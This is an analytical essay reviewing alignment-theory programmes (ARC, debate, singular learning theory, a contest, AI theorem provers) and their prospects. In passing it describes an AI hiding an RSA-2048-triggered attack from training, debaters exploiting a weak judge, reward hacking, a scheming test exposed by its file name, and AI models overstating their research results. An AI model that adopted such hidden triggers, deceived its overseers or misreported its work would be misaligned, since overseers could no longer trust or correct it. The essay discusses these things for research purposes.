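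A company could also use the estimated probability of catastrophe only as a quantity to minimize in training. Matolcsi was more hopeful about this, but his most difficult example still applies. It uses RSA-2048, a published 2,048-bit number that is the product of two secret primes. An AI could behave well until it sees those primes, and then attack. It could check them instantly by multiplying them, even if nobody had been able to find them when the company trained it. A random 1,024-bit string has about a one in 10^308 chance of matching a given prime, so the trigger would add almost nothing to the estimate, far less than the estimate's ordinary errors. Training to reduce the estimate would therefore probably leave the AI's plan unchanged.

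ARC accepts that it needs something more sophisticated for this case, and Hilton also counted estimates "lost in the noise" among the objections that worried him most. ARC could perhaps look for the AI's own belief about how likely the signal is, but Matolcsi pointed out that this returns to ARC's older problem of getting a model to report what it knows.

His doubt that ARC could estimate small probabilities at all is less well supported. When he wrote, ARC's only experimental method had performed worse than importance sampling. ARC's results on random networks now show that a mechanistic method can sometimes outperform sampling by a large margin. Those results don't help with the hidden trigger, and ARC has yet to repeat them on a trained network.

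### Debate

Theorems about debate are closer to a usable training method because they specify the rules of a game that companies could train models to play. In the original 2018 theorem, a judge with limited computing power could settle very hard problems by watching two AI systems argue, but the debaters needed unlimited computing power. In a later version, an efficient honest debater could win, but only if the debaters wrote out a complete argument that a person could check.

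Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) try to avoid both problems in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The estimator gives a probability to each part of the prover's claim. The prover then picks a probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. This is meant to deal with the obfuscated arguments problem. An estimator that cannot find the flaw in an argument can give low probabilities to suspicious claims, and it wins if the prover cannot show which of those probabilities are wrong.

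Suppose the prover has written a large computer program and claims that it works. The estimator may be unable to find a bug, but it can doubt the parts where bugs are likely. An honest prover can answer with enough tests to make the program convincing, even if no single test is conclusive. A prover that has hidden a bug too well for either side to find cannot reliably show that those doubts are unreasonable.

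The theorems guarantee that an honest prover can win if it can break the problem into solvable parts in a stable way, meaning that small changes in the probabilities do not overturn the conclusion. They also guarantee that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using a similar amount of computation, even if the argument is unstable or deliberately confusing.

The stability condition excludes some correct arguments. Suppose a proof has 100 independent steps and fails if any step is wrong. If each step is 99.9% likely to be right, the whole proof is about 90% likely to be right. If the estimator lowers each step's figure to 99%, the proof is only about 37% likely to be right. People can rarely judge a step to within one percentage point, so it is reasonable to distrust such an argument. But a company would lose any correct answers that have no stable argument.

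The guarantees also depend on the human judge answering the final, simple questions correctly, and on training reaching the strategies that the theorem describes. The guarantees cover almost all questions from a specified distribution, so a model could still fail on a few. The first version of the main theorem was wrong because its definition of stability contained a mistake. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the mistake and became co-authors. Anyone who had already relied on the theorem would have had to check whether their argument still held, but the mistake was definite enough to find and fix.

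Experiments have tested simpler kinds of debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for opposite answers to questions about unfamiliar technologies. They chose the questions and judges so that about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas hearing from a single AI adviser did not help. This is a real improvement, but guessing at random would give 50% accuracy.

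AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. When similar AI judges discussed a case as a group, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. A company that replaced human judges with weaker models to save money could therefore lose the benefit of debate.

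*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines code and logic problems whose answers a program can check. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of trusting them. A single critique produced most of the benefit, and removing the later rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. This is awkward for the theory, because its theorems rely on breaking a claim down over many rounds. The problems may have been too small to need many rounds, but in that case the experiments did not test the part of debate that would matter most for a superhuman model.

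Training models with debate tests the theory more closely than asking existing models to argue. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which training against a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes. They say another gave the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. Debate may therefore become useful at frontier scale before anyone has shown that the conditions of the prover-estimator theorem hold there.

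### Singular learning theory

Researchers can already apply measurements from singular learning theory to fairly large models, but the theory's theorems don't guarantee that a model is safe.

The central formula predicts which of several solutions a learner will prefer after seeing n examples. Roughly, this is the solution with the lowest value of nL + λ ln n, where L is the average error per example and λ, the learning coefficient, measures the solution's complexity. Suppose a simple solution has an error of 0.101 and a coefficient of 50, while a more complex one has an error of 0.100 and a coefficient of 100. The learner should prefer the simple solution until it has seen about 670,000 examples, then switch. If a model's bad behaviour depended on the complex solution, developers would want to know when to expect the switch.

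The formula describes an idealised learner that assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, with higher probabilities for settings that fit the data better. Real training follows a single path through these settings, so the formula might not predict when a real network will change.

Resolution describes Timaeus's agenda as one of the few in alignment that connect pure theory with practical applications in models with billions of weights. In 2025 Timaeus researchers used the theory to estimate how individual training examples influence the behaviour of models this large. They also found that their complexity estimates for the Pythia family of language models closely tracked how far a model could be compressed. These results show that the measurements remain meaningful well beyond toy models. But the largest frontier models have around a thousand times as many weights, and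 measuring a model's complexity is still far from making it safer. The evidence would be stronger if researchers used the theory to change how a large model is trained and its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs improved as predicted.

### When the assumptions fail

Machine learning has a well-known example of theorems that were true but of little use. Generalisation bounds limit how much higher a model's error rate can be on new data than on its training data. In a classic version, the gap is at most roughly √(d/n), where n is the number of training examples and d measures how many different patterns the model could fit. For a neural network, d is often at least as large as the number of weights. With a million weights and 50,000 training images, the formula limits the gap to about 450%, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

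In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave the images in a standard training set random labels, and ordinary networks still learned the labels almost perfectly. These networks could only guess on new images, while the same networks trained on the correct labels did well. A bound that depends only on the type of network and the amount of data has to cover both cases, so even a tighter calculation cannot explain why training on the correct labels works.

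Researchers later found better bounds by accounting for the particular solution training had reached. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy proved that a small network would misclassify at most about 16% of new handwritten digits, when it actually misclassified about 3%. Others have since proved meaningful bounds for compressed versions of large language models. But these bounds assume that new data come from the same source as the training data, and alignment is largely concerned with what happens when the new data come from a different source.

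Resolution acknowledges that no existing alignment-theory non-profit has yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale. It replies that theorems can still guide companies even when the theorems' assumptions are not strictly true. The generalisation bounds are a reason to doubt this, since they held for real networks but gave practitioners little help.

ARC's work on random networks provides some evidence for Resolution. The mathematical analysis predicted that without two corrections, the basic method's error would stop falling as networks became wider. When Wu and colleagues removed the corrections, the error did stop falling. They had proved their theorems only for polynomial activation functions, but the method worked about equally well with three common non-polynomial functions. The theory therefore improved the method even where the proof did not apply. The assumption of random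 weights mattered more, and the proof alone could not show how well the method would work without it.

Theorems are more useful as guides when they describe what happens if an assumption fails. In prover-estimator debate, if no stable argument exists, an honest prover may lose, but a dishonest one still can't reliably win. A company would then get fewer useful answers, but it wouldn't reward false ones. A failure of the assumption about the judge is more dangerous. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a judge who makes systematic mistakes could let dishonest debaters win. A company that nearly satisfied this assumption might train its models to exploit the judge's remaining mistakes.

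Researchers could test Resolution's claim by training some models with ordinary recursive debate and others with the prover-estimator rules, on problems where a dishonest debater can hide a mistake in a complicated argument. The judges would have known weaknesses. If the theorem is a good guide, the prover-estimator models should be more honest, and their advantage should shrink gradually as the judges get worse. If the advantage disappears as soon as the judges make a few systematic mistakes, companies would need to find and correct those mistakes before relying on the theorem.

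## Whether enough people can pose and solve the problems

Conjecture-driven theory needs people to pose problems and people to solve them. Problem-setters decide what is worth stating, so they have to understand both the mathematics and the ways AI could go wrong. Solvers prove, refute or improve on what someone else has stated. For example, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun corrected the main theorem on prover-estimator debate without having to decide whether debate was a good way to supervise AI, because Irving and his colleagues had already decided that and chosen what to prove. A shortage of either group would slow the work, but prizes and grants might relieve only one shortage.

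### How many people do this work

The groups are small. Two project reports listed on ARC's website in November 2026 credit ten people by name, besides the reports' authors. The ten include visitors and Matolcsi, who has since left. Six people wrote ARC's 2026 paper on wide random networks.

Resolution started in June 2026 with seven founders and some other researchers, and aims to have 40 to 80 full-time staff by mid-2028. At its launch, it said that alignment had no large organisation focused on theory, though ARC and another theory group, Simplex, were growing. For comparison, Aschenbrenner estimated in 2023 that the whole alignment field had about 300 people.

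### Learning enough to choose a problem

Matolcsi spent 15 months at ARC and never felt able to present its leaders' full views, which shows how hard it can be to learn to pose the problems. Perhaps the agenda takes years to learn. But parts of it may not have existed yet, and nobody could have learned Christiano's newer answers before ARC worked them out.

Clear written accounts would help newcomers, but they go out of date quickly. ARC's 2026 overview says that Hilton's and Matolcsi's guides both predate much of what ARC now considers central.

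The same researcher thinks choosing a function to score an AI's outputs requires a strong understanding of ARC's methods and a decent grasp of the wider alignment problem. Few people have both, and the researcher does not yet know enough to start on the question seriously, but hopes to. Mechanistic anomaly detection is in a worse state because it has no stated conjecture, so outsiders have no definite problem to solve.

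ARC has more definite questions about real-world data, but for now they require too much background to give to outsiders. The researcher thinks ARC could separate some manageable pieces with a little work. The people who already understand the agenda would have to do that work, so they are the bottleneck even for problems that others could solve.

The work of building estimators for new kinds of network is much easier to delegate. ARC could ask one academic to extend its methods to transformers (the networks behind today's language models), another to study Turing machines, and a third to study a system from condensed matter physics. Each would already know the relevant mathematics.

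In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a statistical physicist describes doing this kind of work during a two-week visit in December 2025. The physicist had stopped following technical AI safety closely after 2022, and had never managed to turn ARC's earlier work on latent knowledge into concrete experiments. ARC supplied small projects that suited a background in statistical physics. The physicist found ARC's problems "astonishingly concrete", and much of the daily work was arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard. The physicist was able to start solving problems within two weeks, whereas Matolcsi could not fully explain the plan after 15 months.

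However, the physicist came to ARC through a workshop, not a published conjecture. A researcher affiliated with ARC met the physicist there and suggested a visit after they talked over dinner. ARC usually hires people after a ten-week research visit, which lets both sides find out whether they suit each other but takes up existing staff's time.

### Whether researchers add up

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2023 that alignment researchers do not "stack". If they did, four times as many skilled researchers would finish the job in about a quarter of the time. Soares wrote that whenever someone has the vision to lead, they instead set off in a new direction. In his view, Christiano's work does not speed up that of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, and Wentworth's work does not speed up either of theirs.

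Soares acknowledged that a leader sometimes finds one or two like-minded colleagues, and that with their help and good support the leader might work twice as fast. But he had tried and failed to get several people capable of leading research to pursue one direction together. He gave a deliberately crude example in which every leader's idea would succeed after 30 years of study. In that case, adding more leaders would not make the first success come sooner.

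Soares's evidence comes from watching a small number of unusual people, and he thought their independence was normal and healthy in a young field. A funder could agree with him and still want more leaders, because more directions can raise the chance that one succeeds. If ten independent directions each had a 10% chance, the chance that at least one worked would be about 65%. Real directions are not independent, since several could fail for the same reason, such as neural networks being too irregular for any theory, so the actual chance would be lower.

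His argument also applies much less to solvers. People who accept a problem someone else chose can divide the work among themselves, as six people did for ARC's paper on random networks.

Resolution hopes that even leaders with different ideas can help one another if they work closely enough. It points out that if separate organisations share ideas only every six months, and superintelligence is a few years away, they will have very few chances to build on each other's work. It will therefore bring together several research areas in one organisation, each led by a director with considerable freedom over research and hiring. The areas will depend on which directors join. Resolution thus accepts Soares's observation that leaders want to go their own way, but it still has to show that its directors will use each other's results.

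### What happened when ARC held a contest

The White-Box Estimation Challenge is the best test so far of the reply that precise problems attract outsiders. In the main rounds, each entrant's program had to estimate the average outputs of a random network, using no more arithmetic than about 65,000 runs of that network would take. AIcrowd, which ran the contest with ARC, compared the estimates with averages from far more runs and gave better scores to programs that stayed below the arithmetic limit.

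After a warm-up, the first main round opened on 18 June 2026 with networks of 32 layers, four times as deep as in the warm-up. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) lists $50,000 in prizes for this round: $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000 for the most accurate entries, and $10,000 for the algorithmic contribution prize. Phase 2 doubled each prize, bringing the total for both phases to $150,000, and closed on 17 October. AIcrowd also offered smaller awards for helping other participants or improving the contest.

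Phase 1 attracted 311 entrants, according to *predicting a network without running* by jamesrahenry, a security engineer who came 133rd. Twenty participants, including many of the highest-ranked, published their findings. In nearly all the late write-ups, participants disclosed that AI agents had run most of the experiments, so the number of entrants does not show how many people could have done the mathematics themselves.

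AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling. ARC had strongly expected the best algorithms to be mechanistic and avoid sampling entirely. Several teams ran each network on the same set of 66,048 carefully spaced inputs instead of choosing inputs at random. One entrant proved that, for an idealised, infinitely wide network, this set was within about 0.02% of the best that any fixed set of that size could achieve with non-negative weights.

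Other entrants tested whether better formulas could have won. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) describes a team that took the standard formula method and replaced its estimated averages and covariances with the true values at every layer. No real entry could do this, because it requires already knowing the answers, but the result would still have come only about fifth. This is good evidence that tracking averages and covariances more accurately would not have been enough to win on those networks.

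ARC had hoped that outsiders would improve its methods. The most encouraging result for ARC came from Team Puffi, which added a compressed form of the fourth-order information to ARC's third-order cumulant method. On a matched set of test networks, this cut the error at the last layer by 77%, but the remaining error was nearly eight times as large as the error from sampling with the carefully spaced inputs.

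ARC might learn less from the entry that led the public ranking in August, because its author had not published the method. Its error was about a fifth of the error from the best fixed set of inputs. The accuracy prizes depend only on the score, so a winner can keep the method secret. AIcrowd had removed two entries whose extraordinary scores no published technique could explain. The August ranking was provisional, because AIcrowd was still re-running the Phase 1 entries on unseen networks when Phase 2 opened.

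The contest makes it hard to argue that nobody outside alignment can or will work on ARC's problems. But entrants could submit a rough program, see a score, and improve it a little at a time, which a conjecture does not allow. ARC's matrix completion questions had no such score, and nobody settled them. The contest is therefore much better evidence that people will improve a measured result than that they will spend months on a proof they may never find.

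### Who decides what the contest should measure

ARC and AIcrowd changed the networks in Phase 2 from 32 layers of 256 neurons to 16 layers of 1,024 to make cumulant methods more competitive. This was reasonable, since ARC's theory predicts that its methods improve with width, but a win for those methods in Phase 2 would be little evidence about deep, narrow networks. However many people entered the contest, someone who understood ARC's aims still had to decide which networks ARC would learn most from.

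Some participants wanted to work on trained networks instead, which are what ARC ultimately cares about, but ARC had not found a good way to set that problem. It replied that such a contest would be harder to design, because entrants who knew what kind of trained networks to expect could use a lot of computing power beforehand to fit a program that predicts the answers. A mechanistic method might lose to that program even if it was more useful for alignment.

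Judging the ideas also takes expert time. ARC planned to read the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries to look for new mechanistic ideas that had made a large difference. One Phase 1 write-up was 82 pages long. ARC warned that it might skip entries whose authors made dubious claims without saying they were guessing. A larger contest would attract more solvers, but it would also give ARC's few experts more to read.

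Outsiders did pose some useful questions. One entrant asked where formulas stop beating sampling, and whether width or depth matters more. jamesrahenry ran the experiment and found that both matter, but width matters more. At the size used in Phase 1, a basic formula method and plain sampling were almost equally accurate for the same amount of computation. These results would help ARC choose networks for another contest. But the question was a follow-up within a problem ARC had already set, and it doesn't require an opinion about whether studying random networks is a good way to understand trained ones.

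### What money can buy

Money for alignment theory can now arrive very quickly. Coefficient Giving confirmed Resolution's $160 million grant six weeks after their first conversation, but Resolution expects to need two years to build its staff. The base grant includes a small budget for grants to others. Resolution will pay much more than non-profits and universities normally do, though it cannot match the shares that frontier AI companies offer.

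The British government's AI Security Institute has supported outside research through the £30 million Alignment Project. The institute's alignment team ran the project before several members helped found Resolution. Combining them there with researchers from Timaeus may make both groups more productive, but it did not in itself add experienced problem-setters to the field.

The people who can set problems also have many other demands on their time. Christiano still advises the American government one day a week, and Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that he has recently joined OpenAI's board. He may do more good in those roles than by working full time on ARC's conjectures, but ARC cannot make up for the time he spends elsewhere just by hiring someone who is good at mathematics.

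Experienced mathematicians can move into the field, as Daniel Murfet did when he left a tenured post to direct research at Timaeus. The Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman is a more prominent example. In September 2026, less than two months after the news of his move to OpenAI, he announced that he had co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute and would be its scientific director. He already understood why alignment matters. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that he had watched AI with growing concern for a decade. He had also co-written a 2025 paper on ways that AI could lead to the death of nearly everyone.

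The new institute might help others make the same move. It will be based in the San Francisco Bay Area and begin its first full research semester in January 2027, with seminars, working groups and guest lectures like a university mathematics department's. Tsimerman wants to teach newcomers the existing theories quickly, and to publish through lecture notes and blogs when peer review would take too long. This could produce people who can pose problems if participants learn why earlier researchers chose their questions, as well as the mathematics needed to answer them. A single semester may be too short, given how long Matolcsi spent at ARC.

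Prizes and salaries mostly relieve the shortage of solvers. They can also attract a few people who already have the judgement to set problems, but they do not produce that judgement in anyone else. Resolution says that a shortage of experienced researchers to join founding teams is one of the bottlenecks to spending the available money, and that its own recruiting may make the shortage worse. It does not plan to hire people who still need substantial mentorship, and has asked for ideas about how the field could support younger researchers with their own agendas. Unless someone else trains less experienced researchers, new organisations will mostly compete for the same few problem-setters.

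## How long open conjectures take, and what AI provers change

Alignment theorists could run out of time even with enough good problem-setters and solvers. Many famous conjectures have stayed open for longer than a human lifetime, while some leading alignment researchers think AI could escape human control within a few years. But in 2026, AI systems began to settle old conjectures in large numbers, so part of this objection is out of date.

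### A century against three years

Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimates how long a conjecture usually stays open. In 2014, researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI might develop, collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, along with the dates they were posed and settled. They updated the list in 2020.

They could not simply average the times, because many of the conjectures were still open. A conjecture posed in 1950 and open in 2020 had lasted at least 70 years, but nobody knew how much longer it would last. Leaving out such cases would make conjectures look easier than they are. AI Impacts therefore used the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. If n_i conjectures are still open and under observation just before age t_i, and mathematicians settle d_i of them at that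 age, the estimated share that stays open beyond age t is

S(t) = the product of (1 − d_i/n_i) over every t_i up to t.

For example, if 50 conjectures are still open 20 years after they were posed and mathematicians settle one at that age, the share still open falls by a fiftieth. The conjecture from 1950 counts among the open ones until it is 70 years old, then drops out of the calculation without counting as solved.

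The resulting curve closely follows an exponential decay with a half-life of 117 years. On that curve, the chance of settling a conjecture within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/117), which is about 1.8% for three years and 5.8% for ten. A theorist with 40 independent conjectures would have about an even chance of seeing at least one settled within three years.

The other half of the comparison is how soon dangerous AI might arrive. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano opened a series of public lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge, and that even Donald Trump could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the American military. He told Patel the same month that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher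 if developers took no precautions that would slow them down. Geoffrey Irving of Resolution told Reed in June that he expected superintelligence in roughly two to three years.

Christiano also gave a chance of about one in three that superintelligence would arrive within a year if developers did not slow down. His estimate covers only that year. If the same chance applied every year, a conjecture with a half-life of 117 years would have about a 1.4% chance of being settled before superintelligence arrived, and one with a half-life of three years would have about a 36% chance.

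The warning is notable because Christiano runs the best-known programme of this kind. Yet he also gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI is broadly superhuman. That is several times the base rate for solving a single conjecture, so he evidently does not think ARC's problems resemble famous open problems.

There are good reasons to agree. Conjectures settled within a month rarely appear on Wikipedia, and Bergal acknowledges that especially hard problems may be more notable. Theorists can also replace a purpose-built conjecture. ARC dropped two draft conjectures about circuits as soon as it found their faults, but number theorists cannot settle the Riemann hypothesis by switching to an easier problem.

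Other differences point the opposite way. Thousands of mathematicians have tried the famous problems, while only a handful of people have tried most alignment conjectures. Bergal also suspects that people are more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the half-life look too short. The estimate is therefore a reasonable starting point for someone who knows only that a conjecture is famous. For ARC's problems, their own record is a better guide. Outsiders solved neither matrix completion question in three months, but ARC and its collaborators settled their question about triangles in random graphs.

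### A conjecture that may have no proof

The Alignment Research Center thinks that its no-coincidence conjecture, if true, is probably independent of ZFC, the axioms of set theory that underlie nearly all mathematics. If it is independent, nobody could prove or disprove it from those axioms.

ARC's reason is that a large circuit could have the surprising property by luck. If circuits shuffled their inputs at random, the chance of even one such circuit at n = 20 would be below 10^−385,000, and it would shrink rapidly as circuits grew. But a proof has to rule out every exception, however unlikely, and ARC expects that nobody can rule out a circuit that has the property for no reason.

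ARC mainly wants a specific verifier that probably satisfies the conjecture, and it considers this realistic even if nobody can ever prove that the verifier works. Theorists could still try to prove that the verifier rejects 99% of random circuits whatever advice it receives. A simple counting argument proves this for a verifier that accepts only compressed descriptions. Theorists could also let the verifier accept an ordinary mathematical proof as advice, which would guarantee that it never misses a circuit whose property has a short proof.

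The remaining cases would need tests. Someone could take a circuit that has the property for a known reason, rewrite its gates to hide the reason without changing what the circuit does, and look for short advice that the verifier still accepts. If the verifier passed many such tests, ARC would have good evidence that it worked.

How long this conjecture stays open is a poor measure of ARC's progress, because it could stay open forever even if ARC built the verifier it wanted. Faster provers would not change that, because even a superhuman mathematician cannot prove something that does not follow from the axioms. ARC would instead have to ask an AI system to design a verifier or to find circuits that defeat one.

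### What AI proved in 2026

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that if a network of points and lines stays connected when any one line is removed, then it contains a collection of loops that together use each line exactly twice. Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, reports that people had struggled with the problem for more than half a century. The proof was short, which surprised the mathematician Noga Alon.

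OpenAI then released 372 results on 6 October, from about 4,000 open problems it had given its model (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). OpenAI counts 63% of these results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. The full solutions amount to about 5.9% of the 4,000 problems. At the rate Bergal estimated, mathematicians would have needed about ten years to settle that share.

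This comparison is rough because OpenAI and AI Impacts used different lists of problems. The easiest problems also tend to be resolved first, so each better model OpenAI runs won't necessarily resolve another 5.9%. The model failed to produce a result for about nine problems in ten. But the release shows that a half-life from before 2020 can no longer reliably predict how long a precisely stated problem will stay open.

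The cost has changed as well. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, OpenAI spent between $1,000 and $11,000 per result. In 2023 ARC offered $5,000 for an answer to one matrix completion question.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, specifies where the zeros of a certain function lie, and so limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. Alpöge published only a four-page note and source code in Lean, without a paper (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

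*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how volunteers verified Alpöge's 17 million lines of code within about a day without having to read all of it. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. The volunteers put this statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Formal proofs show, relative to set theory, that two of those checkers cannot accept a false proof.

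Alignment theorists would benefit from this kind of checking because it works even when the proof comes from an untrusted AI system. The volunteers checked an exported copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original could not have interfered with the check. But they relied on a statement that number theorists had understood for more than a century. If an AI system proved that a training method was safe, a computer could check the proof just as well, but people would have far less experience with the definition of "safe".

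### AI systems on alignment problems

An internal OpenAI model has already settled at least one alignment conjecture by finding the counterexample to ARC's hope about cumulative squared error. Nobody appears to have published an AI attempt on the no-coincidence conjecture. That is little evidence of how hard it is, because if ARC is right that the conjecture is unprovable, a company that wants to show off its model has better targets.

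Resolution has used AI for a different purpose, to turn known mathematics into a form that a computer can check. *Import AI 478* (Clark, 2026) describes this work on Heisuke Hironaka's 1960s theorem on resolution of singularities. Singular learning theory depends on this theorem. Many settings of a network's weights can give the same error, and together they can form a shape with folds and crossings. Hironaka's theorem lets researchers change coordinates so that the shape becomes simple enough to calculate the learning coefficient.

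A Resolution researcher first worked with AI agents on two plans, one for people to read and a 112-page version that broke the proof into small steps. Another agent then directed others to do mathematics, write Lean code and check progress. The work took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 and produced about 600,000 lines of Lean. Resolution says it has since used this library to extend parts of singular learning theory.

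This is good evidence that AI can remove a tedious obstacle from alignment theory. It is weaker evidence that AI can solve open problems, because the agents were following a proof that people already had. Alignment conjectures usually have no such literature, so a researcher would have to work out much of the mathematics before writing a 112-page plan.

Outside alignment, formalising research-level mathematics has also gone from possible to easy in six months, according to Armstrong's *Autoformalization is now very easy* (2026). Armstrong and colleagues formalised a major theorem about fluid flow in about 48 hours, producing 414,000 lines of code. A small theory group could now have every proof in its papers checked, including old ones nobody has had time to revisit.

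### When choosing the statement is the hard part

If a proof costs a few thousand dollars, alignment theorists are more likely to run short of statements worth proving. For example, nobody can give the matching sampling principle to an AI prover in its present form, because ARC has not defined "mechanistic". If ARC chose a definition that allowed sampling under another name, a prover might find a trivial, useless proof.

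A computer cannot remove this difficulty. In *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor warn that a Lean certificate shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not that the statement means what mathematicians think it means. Suppose a theorist proves that honest debaters win whenever an argument is stable, but defines "stable" so strictly that no real argument qualifies. Lean would accept the theorem, but no company could use it.

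*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a real example of a mismatch. OpenAI had announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can blow up, and had published it both in ordinary mathematical language and in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues found that the two proofs do not correspond. The Lean proof still proves its own formal statement, but it doesn't confirm the argument that people would read. The paper also proves that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, though people only need to resolve the ones in the statement that matters to them.

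Fast provers should still help people choose better definitions. ARC's researchers had to discover on their own that a verifier for their first draft could succeed by trying a few inputs. Today they could ask a model to look for such a shortcut before publishing a draft, perhaps get an answer the same day, and so discard bad statements much faster. This only works for faults that a trivial proof or a counterexample would reveal. A statement can be true, difficult and well defined but irrelevant to whether a trained model is dangerous.

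*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses that kind of judgement. It distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts can reliably agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they can't. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, while deciding what a result implies about a future AI system is a fuzzy one. The paper argues that people's judgement of fuzzy questions is systematically flawed.

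Bowkis and colleagues worry that AI agents could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment even without trying to deceive anyone. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones people miss. Agents also make mistakes that a person might not think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file named "scheming_test.py", where the model could see the name and realise it was being tested. In most sciences somebody would eventually discover such errors, but a company that wrongly concluded a superintelligence was safe might not get a second chance.

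They also point out that evidence can look stronger than it is when studies share an assumption. If ten results each have a 10% chance of being misleading and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is one in ten billion. If all ten depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance is at least 5%. Resolution hopes that proofs will filter out bad automated research, but ten valid theorems about the same faulty definition of catastrophe would all be misleading.

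Irving is one of Bowkis's co-authors, so Resolution has presumably taken the problem seriously. The paper does not show that people are better than AI at choosing definitions. Bowkis et al. accept that human researchers make the same kinds of mistake, but argue that AI will make those mistakes harder to detect.

They suggest testing AI models as researchers on finished projects too recent for the models to have seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test of this kind by the research group Epoch AI. Human researchers had recently published a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and the AI models had to invent a method that worked as well. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. The models' write-ups overstated their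 results.

GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture three months earlier. The contrast suggests that a model can be very good at answering a precise question but much worse at deciding what to try. But Epoch AI tested only one training method, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The gap may also be closing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities models need for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

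### Whether anyone has to understand the proof

Many mathematicians think a proof is of limited value until people understand it. On 11 September, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields medallists in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but regard solving problems as a proxy for the real goal, conceptual understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of a new idea, which mathematicians would then spend years simplifying and teaching. The medallists fear that companies will produce true and false statements so quickly that this process breaks down.

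If they are right, alignment theorists should worry too. ARC hopes to adapt its methods for random networks to trained ones, which is easier if it understands why the methods work. An AI proof might settle ARC's question about random networks without helping ARC answer the next one.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they have not fully understood. For example, no individual can fully grasp the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof took decades and fills thousands of pages. Nguyen therefore calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury". In the other response, M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, argues that universities have long rewarded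 mathematicians for producing papers, so it would be strange to blame machines for doing this efficiently.

Events since then support both sides. Five days after Alpöge released the Riemann proof, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version about 76,000 lines long, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. But people could not absorb the proof as quickly as AI systems could shorten it. Rubinstein, a number theorist, used three AI systems to help write a 265-page guide to the proof, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Its 22 November draft reduced the central inequality to thirteen simpler hypotheses but did not yet prove any of them outright.

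A proof can also be published without anyone to explain it. On 6 December, Bhatt and Kollár released 4.5 million lines of Lean code from an anonymous sender (*Resolutions*, 2026). The code extends resolution of singularities to settings that Hironaka's theorem does not cover, including number systems in which adding 1 to itself enough times gives zero. A language model wrote explanations of some of the results from the code, but Bhatt and Kollár do not guarantee that the explanations are correct. The extension would add little to singular learning theory, because a network's weights are real numbers.

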